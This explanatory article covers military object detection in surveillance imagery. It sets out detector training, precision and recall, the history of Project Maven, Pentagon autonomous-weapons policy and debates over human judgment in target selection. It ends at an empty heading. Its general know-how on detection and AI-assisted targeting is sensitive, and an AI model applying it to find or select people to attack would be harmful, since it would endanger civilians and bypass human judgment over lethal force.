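# Military object detection in surveillance imagery: machine vision, human analysts and the limits of automated targeting

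## How a detector reads overhead imagery, and what analysts do with the result

Military object detection uses software to find vehicles, aircraft, buildings and people in overhead images from drones, aircraft and satellites. The software draws a box around each object and names its class. A human analyst then checks the boxes and reports what the imagery shows. The United States began its main program of this kind, Project Maven, in April 2017. The software platform that grew out of it, Maven Smart System, now serves every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American military operations), according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

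Armed forces want such software because they have for years collected more imagery than their analysts can review. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, recorded so much full-motion video (continuous video, as opposed to single still images) that some of it was never watched. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. The estimate should be discounted somewhat, because Maxar sells imagery and the images presumably include a lot of empty ocean. But even a tenth of the figure would require about 3,100 analysts, and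 CSIS adds that the Defense Department's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data from separate systems and 3 percent analyzing it.

### From labelled images to a point on a map

Building a detector starts with people going through thousands of images, drawing a box around every truck or aircraft and giving each box a class name. The resulting file lists a class number for each box and four numbers for its position and size. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) describes this labelling as manual and demanding work, and notes that some fields need experts to do it. Military imagery is surely one of them, since few people can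 tell a missile launcher from a crane lorry at half a metre per pixel.

Engineers then train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in the pixels of an image and outputs boxes and classes. A formula called the loss function measures the mismatch between this output and the human labels as a single number, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to make that number smaller. The program repeats this many times across the whole collection of images. Some networks, called single-shot detectors, divide the image into a grid and predict boxes and classes for all cells in one pass, which makes them fast. Region-based detectors first propose areas that might contain an object, then classify each area and refine its position.

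Real examples of military objects are often scarce. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, had only 101 Chinese missile sites to train on, so for their final detector they multiplied the training images 9,504-fold by adding copies with changes such as rotation and contrast. A network also needs examples of places that are not missile sites, so they used the ground five kilometres north, south, east and west of each site, which gave 404 negative examples.

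The program cuts a large satellite scene into small tiles and runs the network on each. The network gives every box it draws a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that boxes scored 0.9 are right about nine times in ten, and someone has to check this for each detector. The user or engineer sets a threshold, and the program discards boxes that score below it. It also merges duplicate boxes around the same object. The detector works best on images like those in its training set. Different terrain, weather or cameras can make it less accurate, a problem known as domain shift.

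In video, the detector treats each frame as a new picture, so without tracking it would count the same truck many times a second. Tracking software compares the boxes in one frame with those in the next and gives two boxes the same track number if they overlap heavily and their contents look alike. A track can continue through a short gap, such as when a truck passes under trees. It can also break, or two similar vehicles can swap track numbers when they cross, which matters a good deal if the purpose is to follow one vehicle home.

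The last step puts the object on a map. Satellite images usually come with coordinates that let software locate each pixel. For a drone, the software uses the aircraft's position, the camera's angle and the height of the terrain to calculate where the camera's line of sight meets the ground, and an error in any of these moves the point. The result is a dot with a class, a time and a score. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes one such system, which searched 119,000 square kilometres of satellite imagery for fracking wells in two hours and marked 3,200 of them on a world map. It took 12 hours to search high-resolution imagery of the Crimean peninsula for aircraft.

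### Precision, recall and average precision

To grade a detector, testers run it on images that people have already labelled and compare the two sets of boxes. The boxes never match exactly, so the testers need a rule for when a match is close enough. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a detector's box matches a real object's box, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. According to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018), testers typically count a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5.

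That rule is stricter for small objects. A car might cover 10 by 4 pixels in a satellite image. If the detector's box is the right size but sits one pixel too far right and one too low, it shares 27 of the 53 pixels that it and the correct box cover together. The IoU is 0.51, so the car barely counts as found. The same shift on a warehouse of 100 by 40 pixels gives an IoU of 0.93.

Once each box is right or wrong, two ratios follow:

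Precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes the detector drew

Recall = correct boxes ÷ all real objects in the images

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) describes how raising the score threshold removes false alarms but adds misses, so improving one measure usually worsens the other. Suppose a set of images contains four trucks and a detector draws five boxes, with scores of 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.70 (wrong), 0.60 (correct) and 0.30 (wrong). None of the boxes marks the fourth truck.

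| Keep boxes scoring at least | Boxes kept | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |

Average precision condenses such a table into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here each truck counts for a quarter of the total. Precision is 100 percent at the first two trucks and 75 percent at the third, and the missed truck adds nothing, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about 0.69. Testers calculate it for each class and then take the mean across classes, which is written mAP. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) calls it the most common measure in the field.

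Mean average precision (mAP) lets researchers rank detectors without choosing a confidence threshold. A military unit has to choose one and accept the precision and recall that come with it. A detector can also have a high mAP because it does well on ships and aircraft, yet do badly on the launchers that the unit cares about.

### What "accuracy" means in a press report

Accuracy, in the textbook sense, is the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct rejections. Correct rejections cannot be counted in object detection because, as *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out, any image contains an infinite number of possible boxes that a detector rightly does not draw. So when an article calls a detector "90 percent accurate", the number must be something else, perhaps precision, recall, or the share of small image tiles that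 a network classified correctly.

One much-reported experiment shows how the meaning slips. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, ran a network over nearly 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China. It produced about 2,100 candidate sites. Four novices with no experience of imagery analysis then went through the candidates, in an average of 42 minutes, about 81 times faster than a traditional search by eye. The combined result of network and novices scored about 90 percent on F1, a measure that merges precision and recall:

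F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

SpaceNews attributed the 42 minutes to the computer, but people spent that time checking its output. A press article that reappeared on beSpacific as *AI Can Help Hunt Down Missile Sites in China* described the F1 score as "90 percent accuracy" and the speed-up as "hundreds of times faster".

An F1 of 90 percent can mean that a detector found every site but 18 percent of the sites it reported were false, or that it reported no false sites but missed 18 percent of the real ones. A pilot about to fly over the area would want to know which. *GATR* ends by reporting recalls of over 90 percent, but recall alone doesn't show how many false boxes the detector also produced.

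### Rare objects and false alarms

Precision is the most important measure for an analyst, and it depends heavily on how rare the object is. Suppose a detector examines 100,000 objects in a region, 100 of which are missile launchers. It flags 90 percent of the launchers, but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, mostly lorries, buses and farm machinery.

- Launchers flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
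- Other objects flagged: 1% of 99,900 = 999
- Share of alerts that are right: 90 ÷ (90 + 999) = about 8%

Eleven in twelve alerts from this seemingly excellent detector are false. Its accuracy is 99 percent, which can be calculated because this artificial case has a fixed list of objects, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9 percent. For even half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.09 percent.

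Such a detector is still useful if people check its work. It has narrowed 100,000 objects to 1,089 alerts and raised the chance that each object an analyst looks at is a launcher from one in a thousand to one in twelve. Attacking every alert would be catastrophic, since most are false. The detector also missed ten launchers, which an analyst who looks only at alerts will never see.

The same arithmetic applied in a real search for Chinese missile sites. Cannaday and colleagues searched the area again with a better network. In tests on sites from elsewhere in China, with four negatives for each site, it correctly classified 99.0 percent of the missile sites and 99.8 percent of the negatives. The search area held 16 known sites and yielded about 19.7 million overlapping image tiles. With the threshold at 0.9, the network flagged 2,079 tiles, roughly one in 9,500, and a clustering program grouped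 these into 354 candidate sites. The candidates included all 16 known sites and 338 false positives, so precision was under 5 percent. The older network had produced 2,100 candidates, with a precision of less than 1 percent.

The researchers had estimated that a detector with 99 percent average accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Lebanon. They worried that so many false alarms would cause "error fatigue", in which analysts come to distrust the tool. To reduce the errors, they checked each candidate with further detectors for the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and combined the results. This removed more than 85 percent of the errors without losing a real site. The result is encouraging, but the method relies on the target having a distinctive layout, which a lone pickup truck does not have.

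Analysts can also trust a detector too much. In the 2017 search, reviewing 2,100 candidates in 42 minutes left an average of 1.2 seconds for each. That may be plenty for a missile site, whose pattern of pads is easy to recognize from above, and the novices' scores suggest it was. With less obvious objects, a reviewer working at that pace could easily fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it did not flag.

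Recall is also hard to measure outside the laboratory, because it requires knowing how many real objects there are. Two of the 16 "known" sites were on the list only because the 2017 search had found them. In a war nobody has the full list, so a unit that follows up its detections can count the false alarms but can only guess how many objects it missed.

### From detection to target selection

Marking a detected object with a box on a map is an early step toward an attack. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven Smart System, describes the sequence the corps rehearses. Soldiers find, identify and locate potential targets, filter them down to those that are lawful and valid, prioritize these, assign them to firing units, and fire.

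In object detection, software draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a score. It might label a long vehicle at the edge of a wood "missile launcher", with a score of 0.83.

Identifying a vehicle is harder than detecting it, and two professions use the word "identification" differently. Computer-vision researchers such as Padilla and colleagues use "detection" for locating any member of a class, such as every pedestrian in a video, and "identification" for recognizing a particular one. For people who plan strikes, identifying a vehicle means establishing what it is and whose it is. It could be a launcher, a decoy or a crane lorry, and it could belong to the enemy or to a neighbour's army. The detector's class label is a first guess at what the vehicle is. An analyst works out both the type and the owner by comparing the picture with earlier images, radar or intercepted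 signals.

The next step is to determine the vehicle's precise location, since coordinates good enough to point another camera toward the wood may be too rough for a bomb. Staff then check whether the vehicle is a lawful military target, whether it is beside something they must not hit, and how many civilians an attack might harm. The detector's box gives them almost no information to answer those questions. This is clearest when the box surrounds a human being, because the class "person" includes both soldiers and farmers.

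The vehicles that pass the filter are ranked by priority. A commander approves an attack, and a unit with suitable weapons is assigned the task and fires. Analysts then examine new images to assess the damage.

Detection ends with the box, the class and the point on the map. Target selection, the decision to attack a particular vehicle, comes after the identifying and filtering. A commander makes that decision, while the analyst reports what the imagery shows. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", so an analyst who reports a launcher has identified it but has not selected it as a target.

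In practice, detection and target selection overlap more than their definitions suggest. Detection shapes selection because a commander mostly chooses among things that a person or software has already flagged, and software that ranks those candidates shapes it more. The steps also now happen close together on one screen. In the department's public demonstrations of Maven Smart System, as CSIS describes them, a user picks an object that the software has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can then order the attack from the same interface. People still validate the labels and give the order, but a diagram of the process can't show how much thought they put into each click.

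### Decision-support software and autonomous weapons

Probasco classes Maven Smart System as an "AI-based decision-support system". Its output goes to people, who decide what to do with it. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. The directive's middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize selected targets and even time the shot, as long as the operator controls the selection. The operator may select a particular group of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as "tanks".

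The same detection network could draw boxes on an analyst's screen or steer a munition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis, describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly choose and strike targets with no operator involved. It also describes the American Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that it waits for an operator to approve each attack. The difference between the two drones lies largely in the rules their users set.

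The directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, it does not cover software that finds, ranks and recommends targets for a human to approve, however strongly the software influences the choice. *Just Security* describes this as a growing problem, since much of the automation now happens before anyone aims a weapon. The rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, described in a letter of concern from Senator Gallego (2026), ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. As of early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

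In June 2026, Bloomberg News reported on a revision to targeting doctrine approved in April, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes humans as initiating actions in current practice and envisions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about it, a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That answer rules out an autonomous weapon, but not software that proposes every target on a list for a person to approve.

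## The 2017 statement that AI would not select targets

In July 2017, three months after Project Maven began, its chief, Drew Cukor, then a Marine colonel, spoke about it at a Defense One technology conference in Washington. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* is the official account of the talk. Cukor said the department would have algorithms running on government platforms by the end of the year. They would detect 38 classes of object, especially for the fight against Islamic State. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do twice as much work, and potentially three times as much.

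He also said that "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon" and that it would complement the human operator.

The department's writer added the bracketed words and cut something at the ellipsis, so the account does not preserve the whole sentence. In the part that survives, Cukor made a forecast, not a promise that AI would never select targets, and he gave no date or condition for a change. He also did not say who would receive the detections once an analyst had checked them, though he hinted at it earlier in the talk when he said that people and computers working together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

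The hoped-for gain was modest beside the backlog. Even tripled output would only cut the 31,000 analysts needed for Maxar's images to about 10,000.

### Reasons on record and reasons inferred

The official account gives only one reason for the forecast, the state of the technology. Cukor said that many tasks, including computer vision, were ready for AI in 2017 and many were not. Computer vision could find an object in a picture, but nothing he described could do the identifying and filtering that come before target selection. The demonstration that had won over Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, was even simpler. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, describes a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. A start-up had taken $120,000 to train it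 on unclassified drone video.

Pellerin, in *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*, reported in October 2017 that Maven's first task was to help military and civilian analysts cope with the volume of full-motion video. It is a small inference that this purpose explains the statement that AI would not select targets, since analysts do not choose what to attack and a tool built for them did not need to either.

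Legal responsibility probably mattered too, although this is a guess, since Cukor's reported remarks do not mention it. A commander who orders a strike is responsible for it under the law of war, and software cannot be put on trial. Under the department's 2026 targeting doctrine, commanders remain responsible for following the law of war regardless of any automated tool they use, according to the Bloomberg story that NDTV carried.

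Cukor also needed technology companies. He told the conference that no "black box" on sale could do the job and that he could only assemble the parts with commercial partners. The department had given him about 36 months of fast-track purchasing authority to work out how. More than 100 companies came to the industry day that October. Because he was recruiting civilian engineers, he had an obvious motive to avoid mentioning killing. But it is only an inference that he chose his words for this reason, and part of the talk counts against it, because he also told the audience that "we are in an AI arms race", which was unlikely to reassure engineers who were nervous about the work.

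### Google's assurance and its withdrawal

Google was one of the companies that joined, and when its role in Maven became public in 2018, it said that the software flagged images for human review. This was much the same limit that Cukor had stated. Thousands of employees still objected to the contract, according to Stratton and Kehrt in The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. Stratton and Kehrt describe the contract as using Google's AI "to analyze and improve drone strikes".

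Both descriptions can be true of the same software. The software draws a box around a truck, an analyst reviews the box and reports the truck, and someone planning a strike reads the report. Google described the analyst's review, while the protesters were concerned about the possible strike. Human review means that a person looks at the picture, but it doesn't determine what that person is looking for or what happens to the truck.

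Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that promise less than seven years later. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that the withdrawal affected Maven less than the headlines suggested. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them for Maven until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place.

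The protest probably had more effect on what outsiders could learn. Soon after the controversy, Maven became exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and its budget is secret. For years afterwards, outsiders had to rely mostly on what officials chose to say about whether AI was selecting targets.

People on the project thought the protest led to deaths. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, and one team member later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for drone cameras. Nobody can test that claim. It is hard to say how much delay Google caused, because the algorithms stayed in use after the company left. A detector can also find a person in a courtyard without establishing that the person is a civilian. A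 Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

### A sincere limit or an understatement

The simplest reading of Cukor's remark is that he meant it. He was an intelligence officer who had complained about bad information for some 15 years. During the seizure of Kandahar airport after the attacks of September 2001, he kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. When he helped bring Palantir's data software to Afghanistan in 2011, it once showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Someone with that experience could want AI badly without wanting it to choose whom to attack. Cukor also gave some of Maven's suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women whom ISIS had abducted, because he thought better intelligence might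 have made an American rescue possible.

The less charitable reading is that the talk of overworked analysts understated a targeting aim. The best evidence for it comes from Manson, who interviewed Cukor every Friday for a year. In the podcast interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she said that much of Cukor's fight was "to go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations". In a headquarters, intelligence staff report what is there, while the work of operations staff includes planning and carrying out attacks, so software that goes straight to operations reaches the people who work on targets. Manson describes the result, Maven Smart System, as a platform full of intelligence for operators to use.

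The dates fit this reading fairly well. Cukor began work on a dedicated display platform with Palantir and others in 2018, a year after the talk, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. Some of the early team were also blunter in private than in public. One job applicant, asked why they wanted to work on Maven, answered "I want to reduce the non-American population", and the team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered the applicant the job. The story is ugly, but it is evidence of the office's mood and only weak evidence of what the software was for.

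Manson's account is limited as evidence about July 2017 because it rests partly on what Cukor said years later, when he knew how things had turned out. Still, she credits him with much of the vision behind Maven even before it began, and nothing he said at the conference rules out a plan to serve operations. Cukor could have been sincere in saying that software would not select targets while also intending its output for the people who did. On the evidence so far, he most likely gave an honest forecast about the technology but left out much of its purpose.

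### What Directive 3000.09 requires

When Cukor spoke, the Department of Defense already had a written policy on weapons that select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The department amended it on May 8, 2017, about two months before the talk, and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023.

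The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security points to a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, saying that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting.

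The directive permits autonomous weapons, which by definition select targets after someone has switched them on. The judgment it requires therefore cannot be a human decision about each target. An officer can exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to release the weapon and against what kind of object, then letting the weapon select the individual targets.

The other requirements in the Department of Defense's 2023 text are more concrete:

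- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- Lawyers must review the weapon before the department acquires or modifies it.
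- For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must give their approval before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapon enters service.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior approvals. So are autonomous weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

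The directive does not ban any type of weapon, and it does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

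The 2023 revision added no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, had already called the fundamental approach of the 2012 text sound, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The document grew from 15 pages to 24, according to a second Breaking Defense article. The additions included the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review, and a working group to help officials through that review. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 version has only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

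### Software that only recommends

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it applies to Maven only if Maven counts as one. It leaves that definition to the department's dictionary of military terms. A map on a screen is not a weapon as the word is ordinarily understood. But Kraus reports that Gen. Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it passed targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, agreed wholeheartedly with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

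If Donahue is right, Maven would fall into the semi-autonomous category, because an operator still decides what to attack. The rules on testing, legal review and understandable controls would apply. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, so even the broadest plausible reading of the current text would not require three senior officials to examine the software before it went into use.

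The rule on human judgment would then apply, and the missing definition matters most here. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer made each decision, but whether he or she exercised an appropriate level of judgment depends on what he or she knew and how long each decision took. The directive sets no minimum for either.

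CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands munitions. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the program that reads the sensor feeds and assigns targets, while officials still think of the autonomous weapon as the drone itself. This seems right, but the proposed definition would still cover only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would exclude a program that cannot fire until someone clicks "accept", even if that person approved targets very quickly.

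A Senate bill would go further and forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Planning is the stage at which recommendation software is used. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that operators would need a way to intervene or stop a system, systems would have to keep records of target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The records may be the most useful part, since without them an investigator can hardly reconstruct what the software showed a reviewer. The bill does not say how much judgment is appropriate either, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that in mid-November Congress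 still had to negotiate and pass a final text, with little time left before the new Congress.

The Pentagon had apparently not published its own update by early December, although President Trump's June memorandum made it due in early September. The memorandum also ordered a review every year after that.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The survey covered officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets of the department's 2021 memo on responsible AI. Officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system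 continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

### How the official wording changed

In 2017 Cukor predicted that AI would not select targets, but only for a limited period. In June 2026 the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", which describes the present and makes no prediction. The word "autonomously", which Cukor's remark did not include, allows for software that picks out a target for an officer to approve.

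The official who gave that answer also said that the department keeps a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical. Another official told NOTUS nearly the same thing in June, citing Directive 3000.09, under which the official said a human operator "has always been in the loop". That official misread the directive, which requires room for human judgment but permits weapons that select targets with nobody in the loop.

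Central Command, the headquarters that ran the 2026 war with Iran, has talked more about speed. Manson told Hendrix that its commander and its spokesperson had both confirmed the use of a variety of AI tools. Central Command also said that AI had helped to cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. Officials present this as an achievement, and it surely is one for a staff officer searching ten databases. But a person also needs time to approve a target, and a figure for the whole process does not show how much time was left for approval.

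Officers have spoken more frankly than the press office about the future. "Ultimately all this stuff will become automated," Donahue told Manson, arguing that adversaries would leave the United States no choice. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. He added that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April, as quoted by NDTV, says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

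Bradley's condition is close to Cukor's earlier one, that people should keep the decision until the machine is good enough. This limit weakens as the technology improves. Someone who objects on moral grounds to a machine making the decision, or because there would be no person to hold responsible, would still object if a detector's precision rose.

The dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concerned a similar limit. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Cukor had made the same argument in 2017, but this time it came from a supplier and the Pentagon did not welcome it. Hegseth moved to label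 the company a supply chain risk, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This appears close to what Anthropic had asked for. It is not clear that either company's limit would stop a model from recommending a target to an officer.

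In November 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level". Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* also reports that he played down AI's role in developing targets, saying the process relied more on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said. This seems at odds with Manson's reporting that American forces were using Maven in combat on a scale never seen before. The discrepancy may partly be a matter of definition. If a detector marks a building on a satellite image and an analyst then writes the report, Michael could call the work human-led even though Manson could count it as a use of Maven.

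The department's plans lean toward more autonomy. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its Pentagon-approved mission is to lead the department "in autonomous warfare". International rules will not be in place by then. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed for binding limits on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Because every member state has to agree, the delegates gave themselves two more years to draft proposals, which may be optional.

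## The first detectors in the field, 2017 to 2019

Project Maven met the deadline Cukor had announced in the same talk as his forecast about target selection. In early December 2017, about eight months after the project began, analysts working with US special operations forces started using its software on live video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. The official account comes from Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed the project while Cukor ran it day to day. After a few days, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After six refinements in about eight days, the figure was about 80 percent.

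Manson later reported a much worse start, in which special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Both accounts can be true, mostly because "correct" can mean several things.

### Boxes, a map and an analyst

Allen (2017), in an admiring article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the work Maven was meant to lighten. Analysts watched drone video, counted cars, people or activities, and typed the counts into PowerPoint or Excel. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson mentions five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

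The drone sent its video to computers on the ground, where Maven's detector ran. The analyst watched the video with the detector's boxes laid over it and corrected mistakes. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then worked out each object's coordinates and plotted them on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. Shanahan hoped this would give analysts "a little bit of time back".

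He also saw the map as useful for targeting. In an interview with OTH Journal, a military publication, on November 16, 2017, he said that boxes and confidence levels were great but that analysts needed the coordinates, "which will allow for targeting and other operational activities". This supports Manson's account in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to target people and objects with AI's help.

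The map may not have worked everywhere at first. Richard Shultz, a security scholar, and Gen. Richard Clarke, then the head of US Special Operations Command, described Maven's early days in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They recall that analysts hoped to add locations to the detections so they could watch and track objects, but could not do so during the startup phase. Shanahan spoke of Minotaur as already doing this, so perhaps some units had it before others.

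### What 60 and 80 percent leave undefined

Shanahan's percentages could be precision, recall or something else, and the difference is large. Suppose a stretch of video contains 100 real objects and the detector draws 150 boxes. Of these boxes, 75 each fall on a different real object, and 60 of those 75 also have the right class.

- Precision: 60 ÷ 150 = 40%
- Recall: 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
- Share of the objects it found that it named correctly: 60 ÷ 75 = 80%

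An official could truthfully say that this imaginary detector identifies objects correctly 80 percent of the time, even though an operator looking at the screen would find it wrong more than half the time.

The figure could also have risen because someone raised the confidence threshold, without any improvement in the network. It depends, too, on whether the testers counted objects or frames. At 30 frames a second, a truck parked in view for one minute counts as either one correct detection or 1,800, so a few easy trucks could raise a frame-based score a good deal. If the testers used video from the same few days that had supplied the corrections, the detector was in effect tested partly on its training data.

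The 80 percent figure is also hard to judge without a human baseline. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had none. Recall of 80 percent would be very good if an analyst watching the same feed would have found half of the people in it, but poor if the analyst would have found nearly all of them.

Other accounts give lower figures. Shanahan later put the initial accuracy at about 50-50, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's AI Problem Is Dirty Data* (2019). Shultz and Clarke also say about 50 percent, and add that the software had difficulty telling men, women and children apart. Kraus, summarizing Manson's book, writes that Maven's detections were incorrect more than half the time. These figures are all fairly close to the 60 percent of the first few days. The 80 percent figure is the outlier, and probably reflects what the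 software reached at one site after engineers had spent a week adjusting it to conditions there.

### The operators in Somalia

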